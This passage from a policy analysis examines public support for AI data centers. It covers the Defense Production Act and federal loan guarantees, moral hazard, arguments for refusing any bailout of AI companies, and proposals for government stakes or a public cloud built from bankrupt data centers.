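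However, the model describes a boom. It assumes that a hyperscaler pays from its own cash, that its capital costs about 6% a year after inflation, and that customers initially pay $10 an hour for each chip. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the facility's value. If a fall in revenue has a similar effect in reverse, a 20% drop would wipe out about a third of the value, and a neocloud with expensive debt could fail. The advice to keep public money out of a profitable industry does not cover that case.

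### How data centers came under the security label

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an order opening federal land to AI data centers. The Institute for Progress supported the order but objected that its clean-energy requirement would slow construction and that its security requirements were too weak.

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency, describing inadequate energy supply as a threat to national security and the economy. Executive Order 14318, issued that July, provided for data centers on military bases.

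The government then used the emergency to justify financing power projects. In March 2026, Trump gave the Energy Department authority to decide which energy contracts suppliers must fill first, and in April he signed five findings that various kinds of energy infrastructure were essential to national defense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* describes the broadest finding, on "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure", as a catch-all for any project the administration might want to support. In that finding, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, Trump blamed the shortage on "financing risks, regulatory delays, and market barriers" and did not mention data centers.

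Data centers would still benefit. Utility Dive cites a forecast that peak summer demand for electricity will grow by 24% over ten years, and says new data centers account for much of the growth. Another of the April findings let agencies spend $1 billion in existing funds on making more grid equipment, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

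### What the Defense Production Act permits

All five findings rest on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The act originally let the president requisition property and control wages and prices, but Congress allowed those powers to lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The powers to prioritize orders and provide financing survived.

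Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A data center developer could benefit if the government moved the developer's transformer order to the front of the queue, though another customer would then wait longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that such government orders could easily go wrong in a fast-moving industry.

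Title III lets the government guarantee private loans, lend directly, give subsidies, buy goods, or commit to buying them later, as in an offtake agreement. Loans and guarantees can go to providers of critical infrastructure as well as to defense contractors.

The president must notify Congress before making loans or guarantees that total more than $50 million. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for any one shortage need an act of Congress. Fifty million dollars is only 0.5% of the cost of a $10 billion data center. But the president can waive these limits to prevent a shortage that would severely harm national defense, and Trump waived the limit on purchases and subsidies in his April finding on large-scale energy.

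Money is the tighter constraint. The $1 billion comes from the 2025 budget law and remains available until September 2027. In the earlier example, a guarantee cost the budget just under 10% of the loan, so $1 billion would support about $10 billion of guaranteed debt, enough for one large data center. The Defense Department has asked for $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, which could back roughly $300 billion of loans at the same rate. But its stated priorities include chemicals, critical minerals and munitions, and Congress would have to pass a separate budget bill to provide most of the money.

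The Institute for Progress wrote in 2025 that the government had never used Title III of the act to support data centers. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), an October survey of recent awards, lists pipelines, power lines, coal plants and an oil refinery, but no data centers. One reason may be that energy projects are easier to justify legally. The act's definition of national defense already includes energy production, so officials can finance a power plant without arguing that AI is vital to defense, as they would have to for a data center. The act's wording on critical infrastructure probably leaves room for that argument, and a president who wanted to guarantee a data center's debt might need new money more than a new law.

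A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would change these rules. It would double the $50 million threshold and end the president's power to waive notice of loans and guarantees. It would also let the manager of the act's fund demand first claim on a borrower's collateral, which would matter a great deal for a data center with other lenders. But it would drop the requirement for an act of Congress for large purchases and subsidies. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Energy Department was still announcing awards under it in October.

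### What other governments pay

American supporters of public finance often argue that rival governments already pay for their countries' data centers. Most of the figures below come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues and from the Institute for Progress.

| Government | Support | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| China | $140 billion from the state-owned Bank of China for AI data centers | Bank finance, so the subsidy depends on how cheap it is |
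| China | More than $150 billion for the AI supply chain since 2014, and up to $47.5 billion more announced in 2024 | State support that covers much more than data centers |
| United Arab Emirates | Backing from the investment fund MGX for a joint venture with France worth over $30 billion, and for a $100 billion partnership with Microsoft and BlackRock | Investment, from which the fund expects a return |
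| European Union | Up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, and a planned fund of €20 billion | Public and private money, awarded through a call for proposals |
| India | A 20-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators that serve global customers | Could save a 100-megawatt facility more than $500 million |

These sums are not comparable with one another, and none of them measures subsidy. If the Bank of China charged two percentage points less than a private lender would, the subsidy on its $140 billion would be $2.8 billion a year. Even the full $140 billion is about a fifth of the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies expected to spend on computing in 2026 alone.

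The Gulf funds both finance American companies and compete to host them. The Institute for Progress worries that their money will draw data centers to the Middle East, since a sovereign fund can pay the upfront costs that a developer would otherwise have to raise. That could leave American models in a region where, in March 2026, Iran struck two of Amazon's data centers in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Gulf investment in data centers in the United States, by contrast, reduces the need for a federal guarantee, though it gives a foreign state a share in the business.

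Europe's experience suggests that publicly funded AI infrastructure can be slow to build. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI gigafactories, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, as many as the Commission plans for one gigafactory. As of June 2026, no gigafactory was under construction.

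Other governments pay for AI infrastructure, but the United States is well ahead without matching their spending. The comparison would be more worrying if private lending stopped in the United States while Chinese state banks kept lending.

### Three claims that need different remedies

"America needs AI infrastructure" could mean that the country needs the capacity, that it needs the capacity under domestic control, or that it needs particular companies to survive. Advocates often treat these three claims as one.

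If the country needs more capacity than investors will build, the government can speed up permits, help the makers of scarce parts, or sign contracts for computing that it will use itself. Lehane says the government is short of AI chips for classified work, and a purchase contract would meet that need directly. In an emergency, a priority order might be enough, since it could put the government first in line at an existing data center and let it pay only for what it used. The government has bargained over service this way before. Brookings notes that when Congress helped finance the railroads in the 1860s, it secured special low rates for government freight and passengers.

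The need for capacity is a poor argument for rescuing the owners of existing data centers, since the machines can keep running under a new owner after a bankruptcy.

Supporters could answer that chips wear out or become obsolete. If chips last five years and a country's stock is evenly spread by age, two years without new purchases would shrink it by 40%. The United States could therefore lose much of its lead if a crash frightened off lenders while China kept building. This risk is a serious argument for commitments to buy new capacity after a crash, but not for repaying the people who lent too much before it.

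A country can have plenty of computing capacity and still depend on a foreign owner or a foreign site. To secure domestic control, the government can lease federal land, make security a condition of support, or build its own classified facilities. If an American data center company goes bankrupt, the building stays in place, but a hostile buyer could acquire it cheaply or the chips could go abroad. The government can block such a sale through its existing review of foreign investment and can restrict chip exports, and both measures cost far less than a rescue.

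Only the claim that particular companies must survive would justify guaranteeing their existing debts, lending to them in an emergency or buying their shares to prevent their collapse. Supporters of that claim would have to show that bankruptcy would scatter a company's researchers or hand its models to a rival power, and that no other American company could fill the gap. Sacks rejected the claim in November 2025, saying that other developers would take a failed one's place. Lehane, the Institute for Progress, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue on security grounds for building capacity, not for keeping any particular company alive. Justifying a rescue would take a further argument.

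### What else the security label has paid for

Critics of the Defense Production Act reply that almost any project can qualify as national security. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidize industries they favor. The R Street Institute, which also favors free markets, blames the act's vague definition of national defense and the president's power to waive its limits on subsidies.

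The allocation of the $1 billion is good evidence for their view. Roll Call reports that the Energy Department set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California, so half the money may go to coal. Another $42 million went to a gas pipeline that New York officials have opposed, and the department announced the funding alongside a Republican congressman in a close race. Vice President Vance announced support for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for a Senate candidate. The administration said the refinery money would lower fuel prices, but experts doubted it, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

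Some of these projects may have military value. The administration argues that coal plants and export terminals strengthen energy security and supply chains. But it didn't have to show that they were worth more to national defense than other uses of the money, and officials don't usually check afterward. Schadlow, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank that generally favors a strong defense, finds few studies of whether the billions spent under the act have expanded industrial capacity over time.

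The weak case for a coal terminal shows that a president's finding is poor evidence of security value, though it does not make computing any less strategic. A better test would be whether the Defense Department would buy the computing from its own budget if it had to give up ships or munitions to do so. This test would miss some benefits, such as keeping hospitals and banks running if a foreign supplier cut off access. Congress could ask the agencies responsible for those services to estimate what these benefits are worth, add that to what the Defense Department would pay, and compare the total with the expected cost of a guarantee.

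## The case for refusing any rescue

Some opponents on both the American right and left would refuse a rescue even if a failing AI company mattered to national security. Free-market conservatives think that competitors will replace failed companies and that the hope of a rescue leads companies to build too much. Progressives and anti-monopoly groups think rescues protect rich owners and make the largest companies larger.

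### Opponents on the right and the left

The free-market argument is that a rescue would prevent the useful effects of a bankruptcy. The overbuilt $10 billion data center in the earlier example earned $7.2 billion over its life, so a buyer who paid $5 billion for it in bankruptcy could cut prices for customers and still make a profit. The original lenders would lose money and be more careful next time. A rescue would also be unfair to competitors that built less because they judged demand correctly.

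Sacks used part of this argument when he ruled out a bailout in November 2025. A year later, conservative writers worried that his own side was abandoning it. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) warned on 30 November that Washington was drifting back toward "too big to fail" with Republicans "leading the charge". He recalled that the rescues of 2008 and 2009 helped create the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026) objected that government stakes in AI companies would concentrate more power in Washington.

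Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urged Republicans to oppose AI bailouts, as House Democrats had just done. In late October, Casar (2026), who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies or the financial firms exposed to them. Casar wants failed AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, and executives who broke the law or took excessive risks to give up their gains, including any yachts and "survival bunkers". According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), the resolution's supporters include the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

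In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), released on 20 November, the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, asked Democrats to refuse public funds for the AI industry in advance and "under any circumstance". The group's director, Jeff Hauser, said the answer to any request should be "not one dollar more". NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges Democrats to rule out any federal bailout of AI industry* (2026) notes that the group named no specific bailout proposal and gave no figures for several of its claims about the industry.

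The group's reasons are partly electoral. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that the Obama administration suffered for years because voters thought it had saved the bankers and left everyone else to cope alone. This explains why a politician might promise to refuse a rescue, but it doesn't show whether refusal would be good for the economy.

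### How a guarantee makes a bad project worth building

Both groups worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. An example that uses invented figures and ignores interest shows how it causes overbuilding.

A company plans a $10 billion data center, with $1 billion from its owners and $9 billion from lenders. The data center has a 50% chance of being worth $14 billion and a 50% chance of being worth $4 billion. Its average value is $9 billion, so the project has an expected loss of $1 billion.

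Without a guarantee, lenders would get back $4 billion in the bad case. To break even, they would need $14 billion in the good case, which would leave nothing for the owners, so nobody would build.

With a free government guarantee, lenders get their $9 billion either way. The owners keep $5 billion in the good case and nothing in the bad one, so their expected profit is

0.5 × $5 billion − $1 billion = $1.5 billion.

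In the bad case, the government has to pay lenders $5 billion, so its expected cost is $2.5 billion. The guarantee makes the owners eager to build a project that wastes $1 billion.

The government could prevent this by charging a fee of more than $1.5 billion for the guarantee. But companies can also benefit from an unwritten guarantee, for which the government collects no fee. Suppose lenders think there is a 40% chance that the government would repay their $9 billion after a crash. They would then accept $12 billion in the good case, and the owners would break even. If lenders think a rescue is more likely than that, the owners expect a profit.

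### Scherer's case against an AI rescue

Matthew Scherer's report for the Open Markets Institute is the most detailed argument for refusal. Scherer finds that defenders of rescues usually argue that a company is too important to lose or that it deserves help. A company may be important because of its size, its strategic role or the risk that its failure would spread. It may deserve help because it is solvent but short of cash, or because an outside shock caused its trouble. Scherer thinks AI companies meet none of these criteria.

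On national security, he accepts that some kinds of AI, such as computer vision, have military uses. But most of the money goes into generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, which he considers too error-prone for life-or-death decisions. He cites Pentagon-sponsored hackathons in 2023 and 2024, and war games in which strategists from the Army War College found that commanders relied too heavily on flawed outputs. He would fund any useful military applications through research agencies instead of rescuing the industry.

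Scherer argues that AI is not too big to fail because it added little, if anything, to US economic output in 2025. He also says the boom takes electricity, memory chips and building materials from other industries, so a rescue would prolong the harm to them.

He responds to fears of contagion by distinguishing AI companies from banks. Bankruptcy can freeze money that a bank's customers need to pay their bills, but an AI company holds no deposits, and a court can reorganize its debts while it keeps operating. He adds that fewer jobs are at stake than in the 2009 rescue of the carmakers. OpenAI employs about 4,000 people and CoreWeave 2,200, while General Motors had 242,000 employees in 2008. The figures omit construction workers and suppliers who depend on data center projects, so they understate the jobs at risk.

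Scherer agrees that much of the economy depends on cloud computing. He expects the biggest cloud companies to ask for permission to buy their failing rivals, and he fears that layoffs after these mergers would make services less reliable. He would regulate the cloud as a public utility and separate its ownership from AI development.

He answers the claim that a crash would stifle innovation by saying that universities and public agencies did much of the early research behind neural networks and the internet. That is true, but it doesn't show that universities could afford to train today's largest models.

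Scherer is equally skeptical that AI companies would deserve help. He argues that companies that claim to be only short of cash can use Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep running while it renegotiates its debts. He would judge solvency by what a company's assets would sell for today. This test is harsh in a panic, when even good assets sell for low prices, but he has a good reason to apply it to AI, because chips lose value quickly. An investor who waits ten years for a railroad to recover still owns a railroad, whereas ten-year-old AI chips are probably worthless.

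Companies might also blame construction delays, local opposition or Chinese competition, all of which Scherer says they could have foreseen. He worries most about a "lucky recession", in which a war or other shock hits the economy first and gives AI companies a better excuse. He would still refuse a rescue, because the shock would only have exposed existing weaknesses.

### Claims that depend on AI having little value

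Some of Scherer's replies would apply to any overbuilt industry. Others assume that generative AI is not worth much, and these need to be tested against evidence that has emerged since he wrote in early 2026.

| Scherer's claim | What it supports | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI is too error-prone for military use | The country would lose little security if AI companies failed | How well armed forces do with it and without it |
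| AI has not raised productivity | Leadership in AI is not worth the price of a rescue | Output per hour at companies that use AI heavily, compared with similar companies that don't |
| AI added little to economic output in 2025 | A fall in AI spending would do limited direct damage | National accounts that separate imported equipment from domestic spending |
| AI companies have no clear path to profit | A company that says it is short of cash is probably insolvent | Revenue after the full cost of computing, including worn-out chips |

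The claim about military use already looks doubtful. Some of the studies behind it date from 2023 and 2024, and AI models have become much more capable since. Scherer himself reports that the US military was using a system built on Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets in the Iran war. He takes this as a warning about errors, but it also suggests that the armed forces would miss the technology.

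The claim about profit is also open to doubt. Anthropic's annualized revenue in March 2026 was almost five times its total revenue for 2025. Revenue isn't profit, but a company growing this fast is harder to dismiss as insolvent.

Scherer's argument that there is a bubble doesn't depend on these claims. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he pointed out that investors in the 1870s built too many railroads even though railroads transformed the economy. He doubts that AI will ever earn back its costs, but he is more confident that it won't do so by 2029 or 2030, when many data center loans fall due.

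If AI turns out to be very profitable, the case for a rescue may weaken, because private buyers would pay more for a bankrupt company's data centers and models. Scherer's argument for letting companies fail is weaker if AI has strategic value that buyers won't pay for. It would then need a plan for keeping essential capacity and researchers in the country.

### Whether anyone would believe a refusal

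A promise never to rescue AI companies discourages overbuilding only if lenders believe it. They have reason to doubt it, because the best policy to announce in advance may not be the best one to carry out later, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

Suppose the government has promised to refuse any rescue, and then a crash happens. A rescue would cost taxpayers $50 billion, but officials think refusing would cost the public $80 billion in lost jobs and savings. The unneeded data centers already exist, so refusing can no longer prevent them, and a rescue looks $30 billion cheaper. Lenders can work this out years ahead and lend as if the government had never made the promise.

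Officials may still refuse in order to discourage the next bubble. But the benefit would come years later, probably under a different government, while they would get the blame for the job losses immediately.

The history in Scherer's own report suggests that a policy of refusing rescues is hard to maintain. Congress refused to save the Penn Central railroad in 1970, then guaranteed loans to Lockheed 14 months later. In 2008 regulators let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and almost immediately rescued the insurer AIG. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, regulators guaranteed all its deposits within a weekend, although federal insurance normally stopped at $250,000 per account. Sacks also sounded less firm within three weeks of ruling out an AI bailout. He wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and added, "We can’t afford to go backwards."

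A government's promise to refuse a rescue may be more believable for AI companies than for banks. If Scherer is right that AI companies' failures would not spread, refusing would harm the public less, and officials would have less reason to give in. The credibility of his policy therefore depends heavily on that claim.

### Laws that could make refusal credible

Casar's resolution would not bind anyone. Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, explains that it changes no law and lapses when the current Congress ends in January, though Casar wants a vote on a new version soon afterward. The resolution also has a gap, because its main clauses oppose help for "insolvent" AI companies, and a company that wants a rescue will nearly always say it is solvent.

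Binding limits are now more likely because Maxine Waters, who introduced the resolution with Casar, is in line to chair the House committee that oversees banking. Manríquez identifies two powers that Congress would need to restrict, since officials can use both without a new vote. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve lend to companies other than banks in an emergency, with the Treasury secretary's approval. The Treasury secretary can also use the Exchange Stabilization Fund with the president's approval, as the Treasury did in 2008 to guarantee money market funds.

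Congress has barred the Federal Reserve from using Section 13(3) to save a single failing company. But it can still lend to a broad group of borrowers, as it did in 2020. A program to buy data center bonds might qualify, even if most of the benefit went to a few companies.

Congress could also ban agencies from spending money on AI rescues. In the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, the institute argues that a bailout has already begun, and it counts tax credits, export promotion and the Three Mile Island loan as part of it. This stretches its own definition, under which a bailout is support meant to prevent a collapse. Its recommendations are more useful than its label:

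- Congress should control any loans, guarantees or purchase contracts that the Commerce Department offers under Executive Order 14318, and could prohibit them.
- Congress should repeal federal tax subsidies for data centers, including a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year.
- Regulators should use competition, fraud and financial disclosure laws against misconduct by AI companies.
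- Lawmakers should say clearly that they will not bail out AI companies that fail.

The AI Now Institute also wants Congress to attach public-benefit conditions to any future federal investment in AI. This is a sensible fallback, but it makes the refusal less convincing, because lenders may conclude that support is available to companies that accept the conditions.

A spending ban would also have to cover the Defense Production Act and the Energy Department's loans, or officials could use those instead. It would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats might find it easier to put the ban in an annual spending bill, but such a ban would normally last only a year, and data center loans run for much longer.

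A later Congress could repeal the ban in a crisis, but that would require a public vote on a decision that a few officials could otherwise make over a weekend. Congress sometimes refuses a rescue, as it did with Penn Central. Even a ban that might be repealed could stop a project. In the earlier example, the owners build only if lenders think a rescue is more than 40% likely. If a ban cut the lenders' estimate from 60% to 30%, the owners would drop the project.

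A ban on spending would not prevent covert bailouts, such as the exemptions and liability limits that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer criticize. Mergers can also serve as bailouts, and Scherer wants regulators to stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the neoclouds cheaply after a crash.

Free-market opponents of rescues would probably disagree with him, because they want assets to go to the highest bidder. If a hyperscaler would pay $5 billion for a failed data center and the next bidder only $3.5 billion, blocking the sale costs the creditors $1.5 billion. Preserving competition may be worth that, but larger losses for lenders would also increase the pressure for a rescue.

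Governments can also make refusal more believable by making failure less painful. Scherer favors "speed bankruptcy" for financial firms, in which creditors immediately take over an insolvent firm from its shareholders. Customers could then keep using the firm while its investors took the losses. Casar wants unemployment benefits and other aid to increase automatically in a recession, so that officials could help workers without saving companies.

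Casar and Scherer also want to protect retirees. This is harder to do without rescuing lenders, because pension funds and insurers have lent heavily for data centers. If the government covered a pension fund's losses on those loans, it would be rescuing a lender, and other funds would learn that they could safely buy risky AI debt. Paying retirees directly, up to a fixed limit, would protect their basic income and leave the fund with most of its losses.

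## The case for public ownership of shares or failed data centers

Supporters of public ownership, like opponents of any rescue, worry that taxpayers will bear the losses of the AI boom while investors keep the gains. They argue that if the public bears the risk, it should own something in return. It could own shares in AI companies that are still in business or buy the data centers that bankrupt companies leave behind.

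Ramzanali thinks Congress should not bail out AI companies or their lenders, but that any relief it does give should bring the public something of comparable value, such as shares. The warrants that the Treasury took in Chrysler worked this way. Most of the 2026 share proposals, by contrast, involve companies that have not asked for a rescue.

### The share proposals of 2026

The most ambitious proposal came on 1 June from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article, he argued that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that the wealth it creates should therefore benefit everyone.

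Four days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. He told reporters this would make Americans "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Officials had already held early talks with AI executives about companies giving up shares voluntarily, perhaps to pay dividends to every household. Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, months before Friar mentioned a backstop, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

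In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. That stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* describes a donation of shares to a public fund, loosely modeled on the Alaska fund that invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to Moon (2026), OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% as well.

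Anthropic's position is less clear. Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, credits the company with proposing a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" and spread AI wealth more equally. In June, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasized taxes. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes an essay in which he suggested a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He mentioned universal capital accounts as another option. After the report about OpenAI, an unnamed source told Freifeld and Alper of Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. Anthropic declined to comment.

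| Proposal | Size | Votes | Who would hold the shares | Where the returns would go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump (June and October 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | The federal government | The public, possibly as dividends to households |
| OpenAI (reported July 2026) | 5% of each leading AI company | None reported | A public wealth fund | Citizens |
| Sanders (June 2026) | 50% of each large AI company | Half of every class of share | A Treasury fund run by a seven-member commission | Direct payments and public services |
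| Anthropic | None stated | None stated | A sovereign wealth fund, in the idea that Sanders cites | Wider sharing of AI wealth; Amodei stresses taxes instead |

Trump sounded less sure in an interview published on 1 October. He ruled out nationalizing the leading AI developers, but when TIME asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump tells TIME the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports no size or terms for any stake.

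No AI developer had announced an agreement to hand over shares by early December 2026. One legal obstacle was that, as of June, no mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says the United States has no formal sovereign wealth fund and that a president cannot create one by executive order (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). The government acquired its Intel shares by converting grants that Congress had already funded. OpenAI has no such grants, so Congress would probably have to decide who holds its shares, who votes them and who gets the dividends.

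### What the Sanders bill would do

Sanders's bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. Each would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the Treasury half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the public fund. It would lose no cash, but its existing shareholders would own half of it instead of all of it. The bill's definition of an AI company includes owners of large data centers and makers of AI chips, so it would probably cover many neoclouds and some SPVs.

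The fund would receive half of every class of share, including any special class that gives founders extra votes. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the public's votes and choose directors for each company's board. The president would appoint the commission's seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. Sanders seems to care about this power at least as much as the money. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments.

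The bill's financial promises are less convincing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or a little over $1,000 per person. That comes to $350 billion. The fund could not sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends for the fund to receive that much. That is roughly three-quarters of the operating cash flow that J.P. Morgan expected from the hyperscalers in 2027, and the bank expected them to invest all of that cash and more. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

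Another part of the bill would make dividends even less likely by requiring companies such as Meta to separate their AI operations from their other businesses within 90 days. Lenders trust Meta's guarantee in Louisiana because of those other businesses. A separate AI company would have less cash and weaker credit, so it would be more likely to need a rescue.

The bill would also make it expensive for AI companies to raise money by selling shares. For every new share a company sold to investors, it would have to give another to the fund. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, with half its shares in the fund and half in private hands. It sells $10 billion of new shares and gives the fund the same number for free. The company is now worth $110 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, the fund holds $55 billion, and the original private shareholders hold $45 billion, which is $5 billion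 less than before. A company that borrowed the money instead wouldn't have to give the fund any shares, so the bill would push companies toward debt, and debt would make them more fragile in a crash.

Sanders could fix this by letting the fund's share fall slightly when a company raises new money. He could also allow more time for the separation, or let the older businesses keep guaranteeing debts they have already backed.

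Analysts quoted by The Center Square said the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. To prevent this, the bill would continue to tax some companies that move their headquarters abroad. That might keep existing companies from leaving, but it would not stop founders from starting new ones in another country.

Roll Call wrote that the bill had little chance of passing while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump could still veto a new version.

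### What OpenAI might gain by giving away 5%

OpenAI's proposal would bring the public much less. Its $42.6 billion of shares come to about $125 per American, and paying out 5% of that value each year would give each person about $6. If every company covered by Sanders's estimate gave 5% of its shares instead of 50%, the yearly payout would be about $100 per person.

The donation could still be a good deal for OpenAI's owners. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Suppose OpenAI's shareholders see a 15% chance that the company collapses and their shares become worthless, and think that having the government as a shareholder would cut this to 10%. Without the donation, the expected value of their shares is 85% of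 what the company would be worth if it survived. With the donation, they keep 95% of a company with a 90% chance of survival, which raises the expected value of their shares to 85.5%.

In that case the public would be providing a backstop with no written terms in exchange for the shares. To avoid this, a government could charge separately for any guarantee and state in law that owning shares does not oblige it to support the company.

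Altman has also floated "universal basic compute", which would give every citizen an allowance of AI use to spend, sell or donate, according to Quartz. If the government paid for the allowance, the scheme would work much like an offtake agreement for capacity that AI companies might otherwise struggle to sell.

### Objections to owning shares

If the government pays cash for shares, it might buy at the peak. If it had invested $10 billion in OpenAI at the March valuation, it would have owned about 1.2% of the company, and a 60% fall in the share price would have cost taxpayers $6 billion. The OpenAI and Sanders proposals avoid this risk because the public would pay nothing for the shares. The government would pay less if it waited for a crash, but its money would then reduce the losses of the company's lenders.

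Warren's objection applies even to free shares. According to Quartz, she worries that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to rescue them and to be lenient on safety rules. Sanders's bill bars the fund from helping insolvent AI companies, but it does not bar the Treasury or the Federal Reserve from doing so. His office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their shares fell. But if Congress relied on $350 billion a year for health care and housing, a 50% fall in share prices would leave it $175 billion short. People who depended on those payments would then have a reason to want a rescue.

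Sacks, who had left his White House post by June, objects to government control. He warned of a growing "corporate-government fusion" and said a "central government AI" could spy on Americans, rewrite history and reward people for approved behavior. He joked that he could almost support Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public about job losses.

This is a reasonable objection to the government holding half the votes in every major AI company, because a few political appointees would gain influence over all of them at once. It is much weaker against a 5% stake without votes. But such a stake would not let the public block a company's decisions, so a government that wants a say over AI would need voting shares, a contract or a law. DeHaven also argues that a part-owner cannot be a neutral regulator.

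Foreign customers might also object. Quartz points out that allies could ask whether an American AI company so close to its government can operate independently, as the United States asked about the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Losing even a small share of foreign sales could cost OpenAI more than a modest public stake would bring in.

### A public cloud from bankrupt data centers

Ramzanali's main plan avoids many of these problems because the government would own machines instead of companies. He expects that neoclouds and SPVs are the most likely to fail. He told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that neoclouds are extremely indebted for their size and that many began as cryptocurrency miners. After a crash, their data centers might go on sale at a steep discount, some in court-ordered auctions. Federal or state governments could buy them and run a "public cloud",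 selling or lending computing power alongside private companies.

He would run it through organizations that already do similar work. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation operates as a pilot, gives researchers access to commercial and public computing. The Energy Department's national laboratories run their own data centers. Congress could authorize the laboratories and state computing centers to buy failed sites, and the NAIRR could decide which researchers get to use them. Critics of the original NAIRR plan argued that paying for researchers to use commercial clouds would strengthen the companies that already dominate the market, and buying data centers would partly address that objection.

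### How a bankruptcy sale would work

Suppose an SPV has built a $10 billion data center with $9 billion of loans secured on the property, and its tenant stops paying rent. The SPV files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which stops the lenders from seizing the property, at least temporarily. The machines can then keep running if someone pays the power bill. Often a lender provides emergency money for this on the condition that it is repaid first.

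The company then looks for a buyer, and a court oversees an auction. The secured lenders can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash. If they think the data center is worth $5 billion and the best cash offer is $3.6 billion, they can take it themselves. The government would therefore get a bargain only if the lenders were pessimistic or badly needed cash.

Suppose the lenders do prefer cash, and the government wins with a bid of $3.6 billion. The first $100 million repays the emergency loan and covers the costs of the case. The secured lenders get the remaining $3.5 billion, or 39% of what they were owed. Certain unpaid wages and taxes rank next, followed by suppliers without collateral and then shareholders, but no money is left for any of them.

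The government now owns the building, the cooling equipment and perhaps the power connection, free of the old debts. It can usually choose which customer contracts to take over. It may not get any chips, because in deals like Meta's the tenant supplies them. It has to hire staff and may need a new utility contract.

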